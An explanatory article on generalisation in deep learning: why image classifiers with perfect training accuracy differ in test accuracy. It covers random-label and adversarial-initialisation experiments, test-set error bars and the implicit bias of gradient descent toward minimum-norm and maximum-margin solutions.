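# Why classifiers with perfect training accuracy differ on new data

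## What does 100 percent training accuracy leave open?

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into "spam" or "not spam". A neural network does this through a long chain of simple arithmetic, whose constants are called weights or parameters. During training, a computer adjusts the weights to make the network's outputs match the known labels of a collection of examples. Large networks usually end up classifying every training example correctly. But classifiers are meant for examples nobody has labelled yet, and two networks with perfect training accuracy can differ widely in their accuracy on those. Deep learning researchers have spent about a decade studying why, and whether anyone can tell in advance which networks will do well.

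### Scores, data and parameters

For an input $x$, a network with weights $w$ computes a score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Two classes are enough for most of the ideas. We label them $+1$ and $-1$, and write $g(w,x)$ for the first class's score minus the second's, as Peleg and Hein do in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024). If $y$ is the true label, the score margin $m = y\,g(w,x)$ is the correct class's score minus the other's, so the prediction is right when $m$ is positive.

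The training set is the $n$ labelled examples used to train the classifier, and the test set is a separate set of labelled examples. Both are usually assumed to be random samples from a single source, the data distribution, so that the test examples can represent all future ones.

A network is overparameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training set. Many writers, including Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, use the word more loosely to mean that parameters far outnumber training examples. Fitting takes surprisingly few parameters. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) shows that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can produce any labelling of $n$ examples, where $d$ is the count of numbers in each input. (Its units are ReLUs, which pass positive values on unchanged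 and turn negative ones into zero.) CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 weights would be enough to fit any labels, even random ones. Real networks do fit random labels in practice.

A network with 123,072 weights can have 100 percent training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and any test accuracy from 0 to 100 percent. The same construction gives a network of this size that fits all 60,000 images, with true labels on the 50,000 training images and any labels at all on the 10,000 test images. Its test accuracy is the share of test images that were given their true labels. So if trained networks of this size do well on new data, the reason must lie in which of the perfect fits training produces.

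### Error and loss

The training error is the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong:

$$E_{\text{train}}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(w,x_i)\neq y_i\big]$$

Here $\hat y(w,x_i)$ is the predicted class, and the bracket counts 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The test error $E_{\text{test}}(w)$ is the same average over the test set, and the generalisation gap is the difference:

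$$G(w)=E_{\text{test}}(w)-E_{\text{train}}(w)$$

A classifier that fits its training data perfectly, called an interpolating classifier, has $E_{\text{train}}=0$, so its generalization gap $G$ equals its test error $E_{\text{test}}$. Any explanation of the gap therefore also explains the test error. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) defines the gap as training accuracy minus test accuracy, which is equivalent. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) shows three CIFAR-10 networks with training accuracy close to 100 percent and test accuracies of 55.2, 70.6 and 85.1 percent, so their gaps are about 45, 29 and 15 points.

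Training minimises a smooth substitute for the error, called the loss, which depends on the scores themselves. Minimising the error directly is impractical because a tiny change in the weights normally changes no prediction, so the error is flat almost everywhere and can't be used to tell which way to adjust the weights. The training loss is the average loss over the training set, though some authors use the sum. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that practitioners often use "training error" and "training loss" for the same quantity, but the distinction matters for perfect fits because zero error and zero loss are different conditions.

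The squared loss is $(y-g)^2$, where $y$ is the label and $g$ is the score difference. It is zero when the two are equal, and a large enough network can achieve this on every training example. The loss can also be well above zero when training accuracy is 100 percent, because a score difference of 0.3 for the label $+1$ gives the right class but a loss of 0.49.

The logistic loss is

$$\ell(m)=\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)$$

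with the natural logarithm. It is positive at every finite margin, and approaches zero only as the margin grows without bound. The same goes for cross-entropy, its version for many classes and the usual choice for classifiers. Cross-entropy turns the scores $s_k$ into shares $e^{s_k}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$ that add up to one, and takes minus the logarithm of the right class's share. To bring it to zero the weights would have to grow towards infinity, so training never attains the minimum, as *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out. In one CIFAR-10 run in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020), a standard image network, VGG-16, had reached 100 percent training accuracy and still had a loss of about 0.001.

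A computer will still sometimes report a cross-entropy of exactly zero. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) attributes this to rounding. Standard software computes $1+e^{-m}$ and then takes the logarithm. Once $m$ exceeds about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, or 5.5 in the less precise bfloat16 format, $e^{-m}$ is so small that the sum rounds to 1, and the logarithm is 0.

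After a classifier fits its training data perfectly, its loss can still fall without any change in its predictions. Suppose a training example has a score margin of 2, so its logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-2})\approx 0.127$. Multiplying every weight and bias in the network's last layer by 5 also multiplies every score by 5. The margin rises to 10 and the loss drops to $\log(1+e^{-10})\approx 0.000045$, a fall by a factor of about 2,800. The same class still has the highest score for this example and every other input, so the training error and test error do not change.

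Peleg and Hein observe that, in the ReLU networks they study, scaling up the weights of any layer lowers the cross-entropy of a perfect fit without changing its predictions. They conclude that cross-entropy is unsuitable for comparing two perfect fits unless one first divides out the scale. Under squared loss, rescaling a network whose scores match the labels increases the loss, but the loss still can't distinguish between networks that reach zero.

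On examples that the classifier gets wrong, rescaling raises the loss instead. A test example with margin $-2$ has a loss of about 2.13, and after the multiplication by 5 its loss is 10. So the test loss can rise while the test error stays the same, and something similar happens in ordinary training. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, kept training an image network on CIFAR-10 long after its training error had reached zero. Between the 2,000th and the 4,000th pass through the training set, the training loss fell from 0.0001 to 0.00003, while the loss on separate validation images rose from 1.01 to 1.18. The share of those images that the network got wrong barely changed, from 8.92 to 8.9 percent.

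Among classifiers that fit the training data perfectly, a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a better classifier. The loss falls when the boundary between the classes moves to a better place, but it can also fall without such a move, so its value alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

### How training arrives at its weights

Gradient descent starts from some weights $w_0$ and repeats one small step:

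$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ contains the slope of the training loss $L$ with respect to each weight, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each weight update. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples instead of the whole training set, so each update takes less computation but is noisier. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and training often takes many epochs.

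Initialisation is the choice of the starting weights $w_0$, normally at random. The widely used Kaiming scheme draws each layer's weights from a uniform or a bell-shaped distribution and then normalises them. Doubling a layer's weights changes none of a ReLU network's predictions, either before or after training, but Peleg and Hein stress that doubling the starting weights can change the course of training considerably.

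Explicit regularisation is anything the designer adds to favour simpler or more stable solutions. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Dropout switches off random units during training. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as shifted or mirrored photographs. The experiments in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* indicate that such measures may improve test accuracy but are neither necessary nor sufficient for high test accuracy. That leaves implicit bias, the tendency of the training method itself to reach some perfect fits rather than others when nothing in the loss favours them.

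With cross-entropy, the steps continue after every training example is right, because the loss is still above zero. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, studied these later steps on small arithmetic problems such as addition modulo 113. Without regularisation, the gradient lined up strongly with the direction that only scales up the scores. This has the same effect as the earlier multiplication by 5, but happens gradually. Weight decay limits this scaling. In experiments by Barron and colleagues on addition modulo 31, margins levelled off with weight decay and kept rising without it. These results come from small networks on toy problems. On CIFAR-10, *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path* (2019) shows the overall size of the weights still growing, roughly logarithmically, after the loss is close to zero.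 This is consistent with the scores being scaled up, though growing weights alone don't prove that the predictions have stopped changing.

### How precise a test accuracy is

The accuracy that matters to a user is the accuracy over the whole data distribution. A test set gives only an estimate of it, since a different random sample of test examples would have produced a somewhat different figure. For right-or-wrong scoring, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual standard error of an observed accuracy $a$ on $N$ independent examples:

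$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}$$

At 90 percent accuracy on 10,000 examples, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9\times 0.1/10{,}000}=0.003$, or 0.3 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors, or 0.6 points, on either side. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

If two classifiers each score around 90 percent on separate samples of 10,000 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$, or about 0.42 points. The standard error is usually much smaller if both are tested on the same examples. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to school exams: if one pupil scores 50 percent on this year's exam and another scores 60 percent on last year's, last year's may have been easier, but this can't explain the gap if both take the same exam. Using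 the same examples subtracts twice the covariance of the two estimates under the square root, and this covariance is large when the classifiers tend to get the same examples wrong.

Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, give an example of two classifiers tested on the same 10,000 examples. The first gets 200 wrong and the second 170. There are 40 examples that only the first gets wrong and 10 that only the second does. Examples that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference, so the question is whether a 40–10 split could be luck. The error rates differ by 0.3 points, with a paired standard error of about $\sqrt{40+10}/10{,}000$, or 0.07 points, so the difference is more than four standard errors from zero. If the same error rates had come from separate test sets, the standard error would have been 0.19 points and the difference only about one and a half standard errors,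 too little to show that the second classifier is better. Pairing helps even more when researchers reuse a test set. With a standard correction for repeated use, Yadav and Bottou find that the paired difference remains significant as one of up to 4,545 comparisons, whereas after 50 experiments the confidence interval around the first classifier's error rate is already too wide to exclude the second's.

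Pairing helps more when the classifiers are more alike, and in practice they are very alike. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images, compared with 62 percent if their mistakes had been independent. With this much agreement, pairing cuts the standard error of the difference between two equally accurate classifiers by more than a third. The gain is similar for language models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives the typical standard error of a difference as 6 points without pairing and 4 points with it.

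Pairing doesn't correct for selecting the best of many runs, though. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained one CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4. To see whether the lucky seeds had produced better classifiers, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The runs in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so nearly all of the spread came from which images happened to be in the test set. Runs that stopped after only a few epochs did differ in quality. A one-point difference between two classifiers with perfect training accuracy may therefore mean very little if someone chose them from a large pool.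 The 30-point difference between the worst and best of the three CIFAR-10 networks with test accuracies from 55.2 to 85.1 percent is too large to dismiss this way, since it is about fifty standard errors even without pairing.

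## How far apart can two perfect fits be on new data?

In experiments, image classifiers with 100 percent training accuracy have had test accuracies ranging from chance level to above 95 percent. Most of that range comes from large changes to the architecture, labels, loss, or initial weights. When only the random seed changes, test accuracy usually differs by less than one percentage point.

### Different architectures, same labels

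*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* reports results for five networks trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation. All five reached 100 percent training accuracy on the same 50,000 images with their true labels. They were all trained with SGD, with a starting learning rate of 0.1 for the two Inception networks and 0.01 for the others. The last two columns come from a second experiment, which used random labels.

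| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels (%) | Training accuracy, random labels (%) | Test accuracy, random labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

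Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The bottom two are fully connected, so every unit in the first layer has its own weight for every pixel, and the design doesn't specify which pixels are neighbours. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network for each batch of examples. With true labels, the best and worst of these perfect fits are 35 points apart on new data. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), a republication of the paper, gives the same figures.

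The number of parameters doesn't explain the ranking, since the network with three hidden layers has the most parameters but scores 33 points below Inception. Explicit regularisation matters less here than architecture. Random cropping raises Inception's test accuracy by 3.6 points, and weight decay alone raises it by 0.3.

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, matched the parameter counts more closely. They used SGD to train a convolutional network (a ResNet-18) with 269,722 parameters and a linear model with 298,369. The linear model's inputs were the pixel values and the products of pairs of pixels. Both models fitted CIFAR-10's training images perfectly, but test accuracy was 92 percent for the network and 49 percent for the linear model.

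A similar contrast appears without gradient descent. A Gaussian kernel classifier scores a new image by its similarity to each training image, and solving one system of linear equations can make it fit the training labels exactly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, this classifier reaches 54 percent test accuracy on raw CIFAR-10 pixels and 83 percent when the images first pass through a convolutional network with 32,000 random filters. The filters are untrained, so the extra 29 points must come from the way a convolutional network processes images rather than from learned features.

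### Same network, random labels

The last two columns of the table come from a randomisation test. The researchers gave every training image a new label, drawn at random from the ten classes, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They then trained the same networks with the same settings. Random labels have no connection to the images, so nothing a network learns from them can help it classify new images, and test accuracy has to be about 10 percent.

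Three of the five networks fitted every random label and the other two fitted more than 99 percent, although the researchers had expected training to stall or slow down badly. With all labels random, Inception's test accuracy dropped by 76 percentage points while its training accuracy stayed at 100 percent. When only some labels were random, its test accuracy dropped by less. The networks could also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, the larger Inception V3 fitted 95.2 percent of about 1.28 million random labels from 1,000 classes, although nobody had tuned its settings for the task.

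Attri and Guth (2026) ran a version of this test in *Memorization in image classification*, with 20 small convolutional networks per condition. The networks took longer to fit random labels than true ones, but not dramatically longer. Attri and Guth modelled the number of passes needed for 95 percent training accuracy as $a+b/n$, where $n$ is the number of training images. For all of CIFAR-10, the fitted formula gives about 12 passes with true labels and 36 with random ones.

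Networks that had learned the true labels mostly made the same predictions on unseen images. Those that had fitted the same random labels made different predictions, and their confidence in them increased as training went on. Across different starting weights, the predicted class for a test image was spread evenly over the ten classes. So fitting the random labels fixed the predictions only on the training images, and predictions on other images depended on the starting weights. If these networks had simply copied the label of the most similar training image, using the same measure of similarity, they would have made the same predictions on new images.

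Not every network can memorise its whole training set. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), an LSTM, a network for sequences, lacked the capacity to fit all of its random labels. Newer and larger architectures also take a lot of computation to test. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the ImageNet test with Inception V3 over 250 epochs, but leaves out ResNet-50 and a vision transformer for this reason.

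### Why measuring capacity doesn't help

The network with $2n+d$ weights that can fit any $n$ labels is simple enough to build by hand. First choose a direction $a$ and reduce each training input $z_i$ to a single number $x_i=\langle a,z_i\rangle$, so that no two inputs get the same number. Sort the inputs by this number and place a threshold just before each one, so that $b_1<x_1<b_2<x_2<\dots<b_n<x_n$. The network computes

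$$c(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\max\{\langle a,z\rangle-b_j,\,0\}$$

The first input exceeds only the first threshold, so its output depends only on $w_1$, which can be set to give the right label. The second input's output depends on $w_1$ and $w_2$. Since $w_1$ is already fixed, $w_2$ can be set to get this label right, and so on up to $w_n$. This takes $d$ numbers for $a$, $n$ thresholds and $n$ output weights.

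Suppose three inputs have the values 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$. The output weights are then 2, $-8$ and 16. If the third label were $-1$, the last weight would be 12 and the others would stay the same. The network can fit any labels this way. Its output zigzags between the training points along an arbitrary direction, so there is no reason to expect it to do well on new data.

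Classical learning theory bounds the generalisation gap using a measure of how many labellings a class of functions can fit. The VC dimension $V$ is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way with two labels. A typical bound on the gap is of order $\sqrt{V/n}$, where $n is the number of training examples. But a network with $2n+d$ weights can produce every labelling of $n$ inputs of dimension $d$, so $V$ is at least $n$ and the bound is around 1 or more. This is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1, or 100 percentage points.

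Rademacher complexity uses the actual training inputs:

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal H)=\operatorname*{average}_{\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n}\;\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\;\frac{\sigma_1h(x_1)+\dots+\sigma_nh(x_n)}{n}$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the class of functions, and each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, chosen by a fair coin toss. The formula measures how well the best function in the class can match the coin tosses, on average over all tosses. This is almost the randomisation test. If some function $h$ matches every toss, the average of the products $\sigma_i h(x_i)$ is 1, the largest value possible for predictions of $\pm1$. The standard bound for two-class problems adds this number to the training error, plus a small term that shrinks as $n$ grows. When the number is 1, the bound guarantees only that the test error is at most 100 percent.

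Neither quantity depends on the labels, so a bound computed from either one and the training error is the same for the Inception network that learned true labels and the one that fitted random labels. The first network has a gap of about 14 points and the second has a gap of about 90. To hold for the second network, the bound must be at least about 90 points, so it can't explain the first network's success. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* makes the same objection to uniform stability, which measures how much replacing a single training example can change the result of training. Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm and doesn't depend on the actual labels.

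*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label result counts against the idea that SGD reaches only a small, simple part of what the network can represent. If SGD were limited to a simple class, the generalisation gap would be small. Test error on random labels is necessarily high, so training error would have to be high too, but it was nearly zero. Adding weight decay doesn't save the argument, since Inception still fitted all of the random labels and the one-hidden-layer network fitted 99.21 percent, though AlexNet's training failed to converge. The result doesn't rule out explanations that depend on the particular labels, or on the weights that training reaches with them.

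### Same network and labels, different starting weights

The two Inception networks are perfect fits to different training sets, since their labels differ. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, kept the true labels and the architecture, and changed only the starting weights. They produced the bad start, which they call an adversarial initialisation, in three steps and then trained normally:

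1. Make $R$ copies of every training image, and in each copy set a random $N$ percent of the pixels to zero.
2. Give each copy a random label.
3. Train the network on these copies, from ordinary random weights, until it fits all of them.
4. Keep the weights, throw away the copies, and train on the original images with their true labels.

The first three steps don't require the true labels. The last step used plain SGD, without data augmentation, weight decay or momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 reached 100 percent training accuracy from both ordinary random weights and the bad start. Over five runs each, its test accuracy averaged 84.8 percent from the random weights and 56.0 percent from the bad start. Test accuracy fell as the number of copies grew, quickly at first and then more slowly. On CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes,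 some networks lost as much as 40 points of test accuracy.

In a toy example, Liu and colleagues trained a small network to separate two well-spaced clouds of 50 points each. Starting from random weights, SGD put the boundary through the middle of the gap. When they trained the network on random labels first, SGD still separated the clouds perfectly, but the boundary was needlessly complicated and passed close to some of the points.

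They also measured how far the weights moved from a start $W_1$ to an end $W_2$:

$$d(W_1,W_2)=\frac{\lVert W_1-W_2\rVert}{\lVert W_2\rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, plain SGD moved the weights by 0.95 when it learned the true labels from a random start, and by 0.87 when it fitted random labels. Going from the random-label solution to a perfect fit of the true labels moved them by only 0.21. SGD apparently changed the weights just enough to get the training labels right, and left much of the earlier solution in place. The bad fit was also no farther from the random starting weights than the good one (0.88 against 0.95), so this distance wouldn't have identified it as the bad fit.

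With augmentation, weight decay and momentum all in use, the distance from the bad start rose to 12.4. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that the three measures drive SGD far from the bad start. That may be true, but much of the distance could come from the weights shrinking, because the formula divides by the length of the final weights and weight decay reduces that length. A value of 12.4 is possible only if the starting weights were at least 11.4 times as long as the final ones.

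The test accuracies are better evidence that the repair worked:

| Added to plain SGD | Random start (%) | Bad start (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8 | 56.0 | 28.8 |
| Augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 | 4.0 |
| Weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 | 4.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 | 0.2 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7 | 94.2 | 0.5 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4 | 92.8 | 0.7 |
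| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1 | 88.9 | 0.1 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0.0 |

Each measure alone recovers most of the lost accuracy, and any two bring the difference below one point. Liu and colleagues write that no single measure restores the accuracy of a random start, but momentum comes within 0.2 points, which is about the variation between runs. This fits poorly with their conclusion that explicit regularisation is responsible for the recovery, because momentum doesn't penalise complicated solutions. At their setting of 0.9, a run of similar gradients builds up to steps ten times as long, so the longer steps may be what helps. They also note that a few steps at an enormous learning rate could get plain SGD out of a bad start.

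The table also suggests that the earlier finding, that networks do well without explicit regularisation, seems to depend partly on starting from ordinary random weights. Dropping all three measures lowers ResNet18's test accuracy by about 10 points from a random start and by 39 points from the bad start.

### Training on purpose for a bad fit

Huang and colleagues changed the loss instead of the starting weights. They added a "poison" term that rewards wrong answers on a second set of examples:

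$$L(w)=\frac{1-\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t}-\log p_w(x,y)+\frac{\beta}{|D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}-\log\big[1-p_w(x,y)\big]$$

$D_t$ is the training set, $D_p$ is the poison set, and $p_w(x,y)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is small when the network gets the poison examples wrong, and $\beta$ sets its weight. A large enough network can make both terms almost zero, fitting the training set perfectly while failing on other examples from the same source.

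The experiment used a ResNet-18 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with 531,000 extra labelled images that can serve as poison. Both runs started from the same weights and used the same settings except for $\beta$, and both networks reached 100 percent accuracy on the same training labels. Test accuracy was 97.1 percent after ordinary training and 28.2 percent after poisoned training, a difference of about 69 points.

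Such bad fits also seem to lie near the weights that ordinary training passes through. On a toy problem with two classes arranged in a spiral, Huang and colleagues followed an ordinary SGD run and started poisoned training from its weights after every tenth epoch. Each time, they found a nearly perfect fit close by with test accuracy below 53 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The ordinary run finished at 98.5 percent.

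Training also misses perfect fits that are more accurate on new data than the ones it finds. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on 1, 10 and 100 percent of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The network trained on all the digits also had a low loss on the 1 percent subset. In principle, training on that subset alone could have reached the same weights, and so a much higher test accuracy, but it never did in their experiments.

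### Different random seeds

Ordinary training produces much smaller differences than these extremes. *Learning to be Reproducible* (2026) reports standard deviations between seeds of 0.14 points for a ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10 and 0.12 for a VGG-16. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 network with 500 seeds and found that accuracies around 90.5 percent were about as common as accuracies around 91 percent. Liu and colleagues' five plain ResNet18 runs from random weights all reached perfect training accuracy, and their test accuracy varied by about 0.19 points, roughly 1/150 of the drop caused by the bad start.

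Most of this small spread reflects which images happen to be in the test set, as Jordan's 60,000 CIFAR-10 runs showed. The results for single images explain why. One image was right in 36.2 percent of the runs and another in 60.7 percent. If the two results were independent, both would be right in 21.97 percent of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83. Most pairs of images behaved like this, as if each run tossed a separate biased coin for every image. If run $h$ gets image $i$ wrong with probability $\varepsilon_i$, independent tosses give the test error over $n$ images a variance of

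$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Only the small excess is evidence of real differences in accuracy over the whole data distribution, and Jordan estimates their standard deviation at 0.033 points. An estimate from 1,000 ImageNet runs is 0.034 points.

Seeds don't always agree this closely. On ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings instead of photographs, the same ImageNet networks had a standard deviation of 0.257 points by Jordan's estimate. For BERT-large, a 2018 language model, the standard deviation was 2.08 points across 1,000 rounds of further training on a task about whether two sentences mean the same thing. Unlike the CIFAR-10 runs, some of the BERT-large runs really were better than others.

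Classifiers with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in other properties. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often one can prove that small changes to an input won't change the predicted class. Across only 10 seeds, that rate had a standard deviation of 28.8 points, and the best and worst seeds were 83 points apart.

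## Which perfect fit does gradient descent prefer?

In a linear model with the squared loss, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting weights. With the logistic loss, it turns very slowly towards the perfect fit whose boundary between the classes is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Mathematicians have proved both results, but they have proved less about deep networks. Other training methods lead to other fits, and it is unclear how much of a network's test accuracy these tendencies explain.

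### Squared loss: the nearest fit

A linear model multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is $g(w,x)=\langle w,x\rangle$. If it has more weights than training examples, it usually has infinitely many perfect fits. The squared loss, summed over the training set, has the gradient

$$\nabla L(w)=-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-\langle w,x_i\rangle\big)\,x_i$$

The gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so each step of gradient descent adds some combination of those inputs to the weights. Training therefore never changes any part of the starting weights $w_0$ that is perpendicular to all the training inputs.

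Suppose training ends at weights $w$ whose scores match every label, and let $w'$ be any other weights that do the same. Both give each training input the same score, so $w'-w$ is perpendicular to every training input. But $w-w_0$ is a combination of training inputs, so the two differences are perpendicular to each other, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\lVert w'-w_0\rVert^2=\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2+\lVert w'-w\rVert^2$$

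The other fit $w'$ is therefore farther from the start than $w$. If training starts from zero, it ends at the perfect fit with the shortest weight vector, known as the minimum-norm solution. The same holds for SGD, because the gradient of a small batch is also a combination of training inputs.

A model with two weights and a single training point, $(1,1)$ with label $+1$, fits that point exactly whenever its weights add up to 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, training from $(0,0)$ ends at $(0.5,0.5)$, and training from $(1,-1)$ ends at $(1.5,-0.5)$. Both models give the training point a score of 1, but they give the new point $(0,1)$ scores of $0.5$ and $-0.5$, so they put it in opposite classes. More training wouldn't change either model, because the gradient is zero at both solutions.

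The disagreement comes entirely from the starting weights $(1,-1)$, which are perpendicular to the training input. Something similar may explain why plain SGD didn't correct a bad start in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, although the proof doesn't apply to their networks, which aren't linear.

### Logistic loss: the widest margin

The logistic loss has no minimum to end at, so the weights keep growing. Only their direction matters for the predictions of a linear model. The distance from a training example to the boundary is $m_i/\lVert w\rVert$, its score margin divided by the length of the weight vector. The maximum-margin classifier makes the smallest of these distances as large as possible. Up to scale, it is the solution of

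$$\hat w=\arg\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge 1\ \text{for every } i$$

This is also the classifier that a support vector machine, an older learning method, computes on purpose.

Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds the same direction without being told to. They assume that some linear model classifies all the training examples correctly, that the learning rate is small enough, and that the loss is smooth and falls off exponentially at large margins, as the logistic loss does. Then, from any starting weights,

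$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t)$$

where $t$ counts the steps. The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows at most like $\log\log t$, and for almost all datasets it stays bounded. The first term eventually dwarfs it, so the direction of $w(t)$ tends to that of $\hat w$.

Gradient descent favors the maximum-margin solution because of the loss's exponential tail. With the loss $e^{-m}$, each step moves the weights along $\sum_i e^{-m_i}y_ix_i$, so examples with small margins count for much more. An example with a margin of 10 has $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the influence of one with a margin of 20. As the weights grow, these ratios grow too, until only the examples closest to the boundary have any effect. The weights end up as a sum of positive multiples of $y_ix_i$ for those examples, while all other examples lie farther away. These conditions identify the maximum-margin solution. Soudry and colleagues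 report that losses with heavier tails, such as ones that fall like a power of the margin, don't lead to the maximum margin.

The direction converges extremely slowly. Its error falls only like $1/\log t$, while the training loss falls like $1/t$. Halving the error requires squaring the number of steps, so a thousand steps become a million, and halving it again takes a trillion. In the CIFAR-10 run by Soudry and colleagues, the length of the last layer's weights grew from 13.6 after 50 epochs to 20.3 after 400 and 27.5 after 4,000. This is close to the logarithmic growth in the formula, although the theorem doesn't cover a whole deep network.

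The starting weights make no difference in the limit of infinite training, but they can affect predictions for a very long time. With the logistic loss and the single training point $(1,1)$, training from $(k,-k)$ leads to weights $(k+a,-k+a)$, where $a$ grows roughly like half the logarithm of the training time. The new point $(0,1)$ has the score $a-k$. With $k=1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, this score takes about 40 steps to become positive, as it is for the maximum-margin classifier. With $k=10$, it takes about 2.4 billion steps, even though the model classifies the training point correctly after one step.

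Slow convergence to the maximum-margin direction doesn't necessarily mean poor test accuracy. Vardi's (2022) survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, describes a proof by Ohad Shamir that, well before it converges, gradient descent reaches a large enough margin on enough of the training set to generalise well.

### What carries over to deep networks

The strongest extension to deep networks concerns homogeneous ones. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies its scores by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. ReLU networks have this property if they have no bias terms and no skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer and add it back in later. $L$ is then the number of layers. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied the normalised margin

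$$\bar\gamma(w)=\frac{\min_i m_i}{\lVert w\rVert^{L}}$$

Dividing by $\lVert w\rVert^L$ removes the effect of scaling all the weights together, so the normalised margin can rise only if the direction of the weights changes.

The theorem requires a loss with an exponential tail and a network whose training loss falls below a threshold at some point. For the logistic loss, summed over the training set, the threshold is $\ln 2\approx 0.693$. A single wrong prediction adds at least that much to the loss, so a network below the threshold classifies every training example correctly. For gradient descent with finite steps, the theorem also requires the scores to depend smoothly on the weights, which rules out ReLU networks. For those, the proof uses gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

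Under these assumptions, Lyu and Li proved that a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls once the loss is below the threshold, and that the gap between the smoothed and true versions vanishes over time. They also showed where the direction of the weights can end up. It approaches stationary points of the problem

$$\min_w \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad m_i\ge 1\ \text{for every } i$$

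In problems with constraints, stationary points (technically, KKT points) are the counterpart of places where a slope is zero. Vardi stresses that every optimum of this problem is a stationary point, but a stationary point needn't be optimal, even among nearby points. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a network reaches the largest possible margin.

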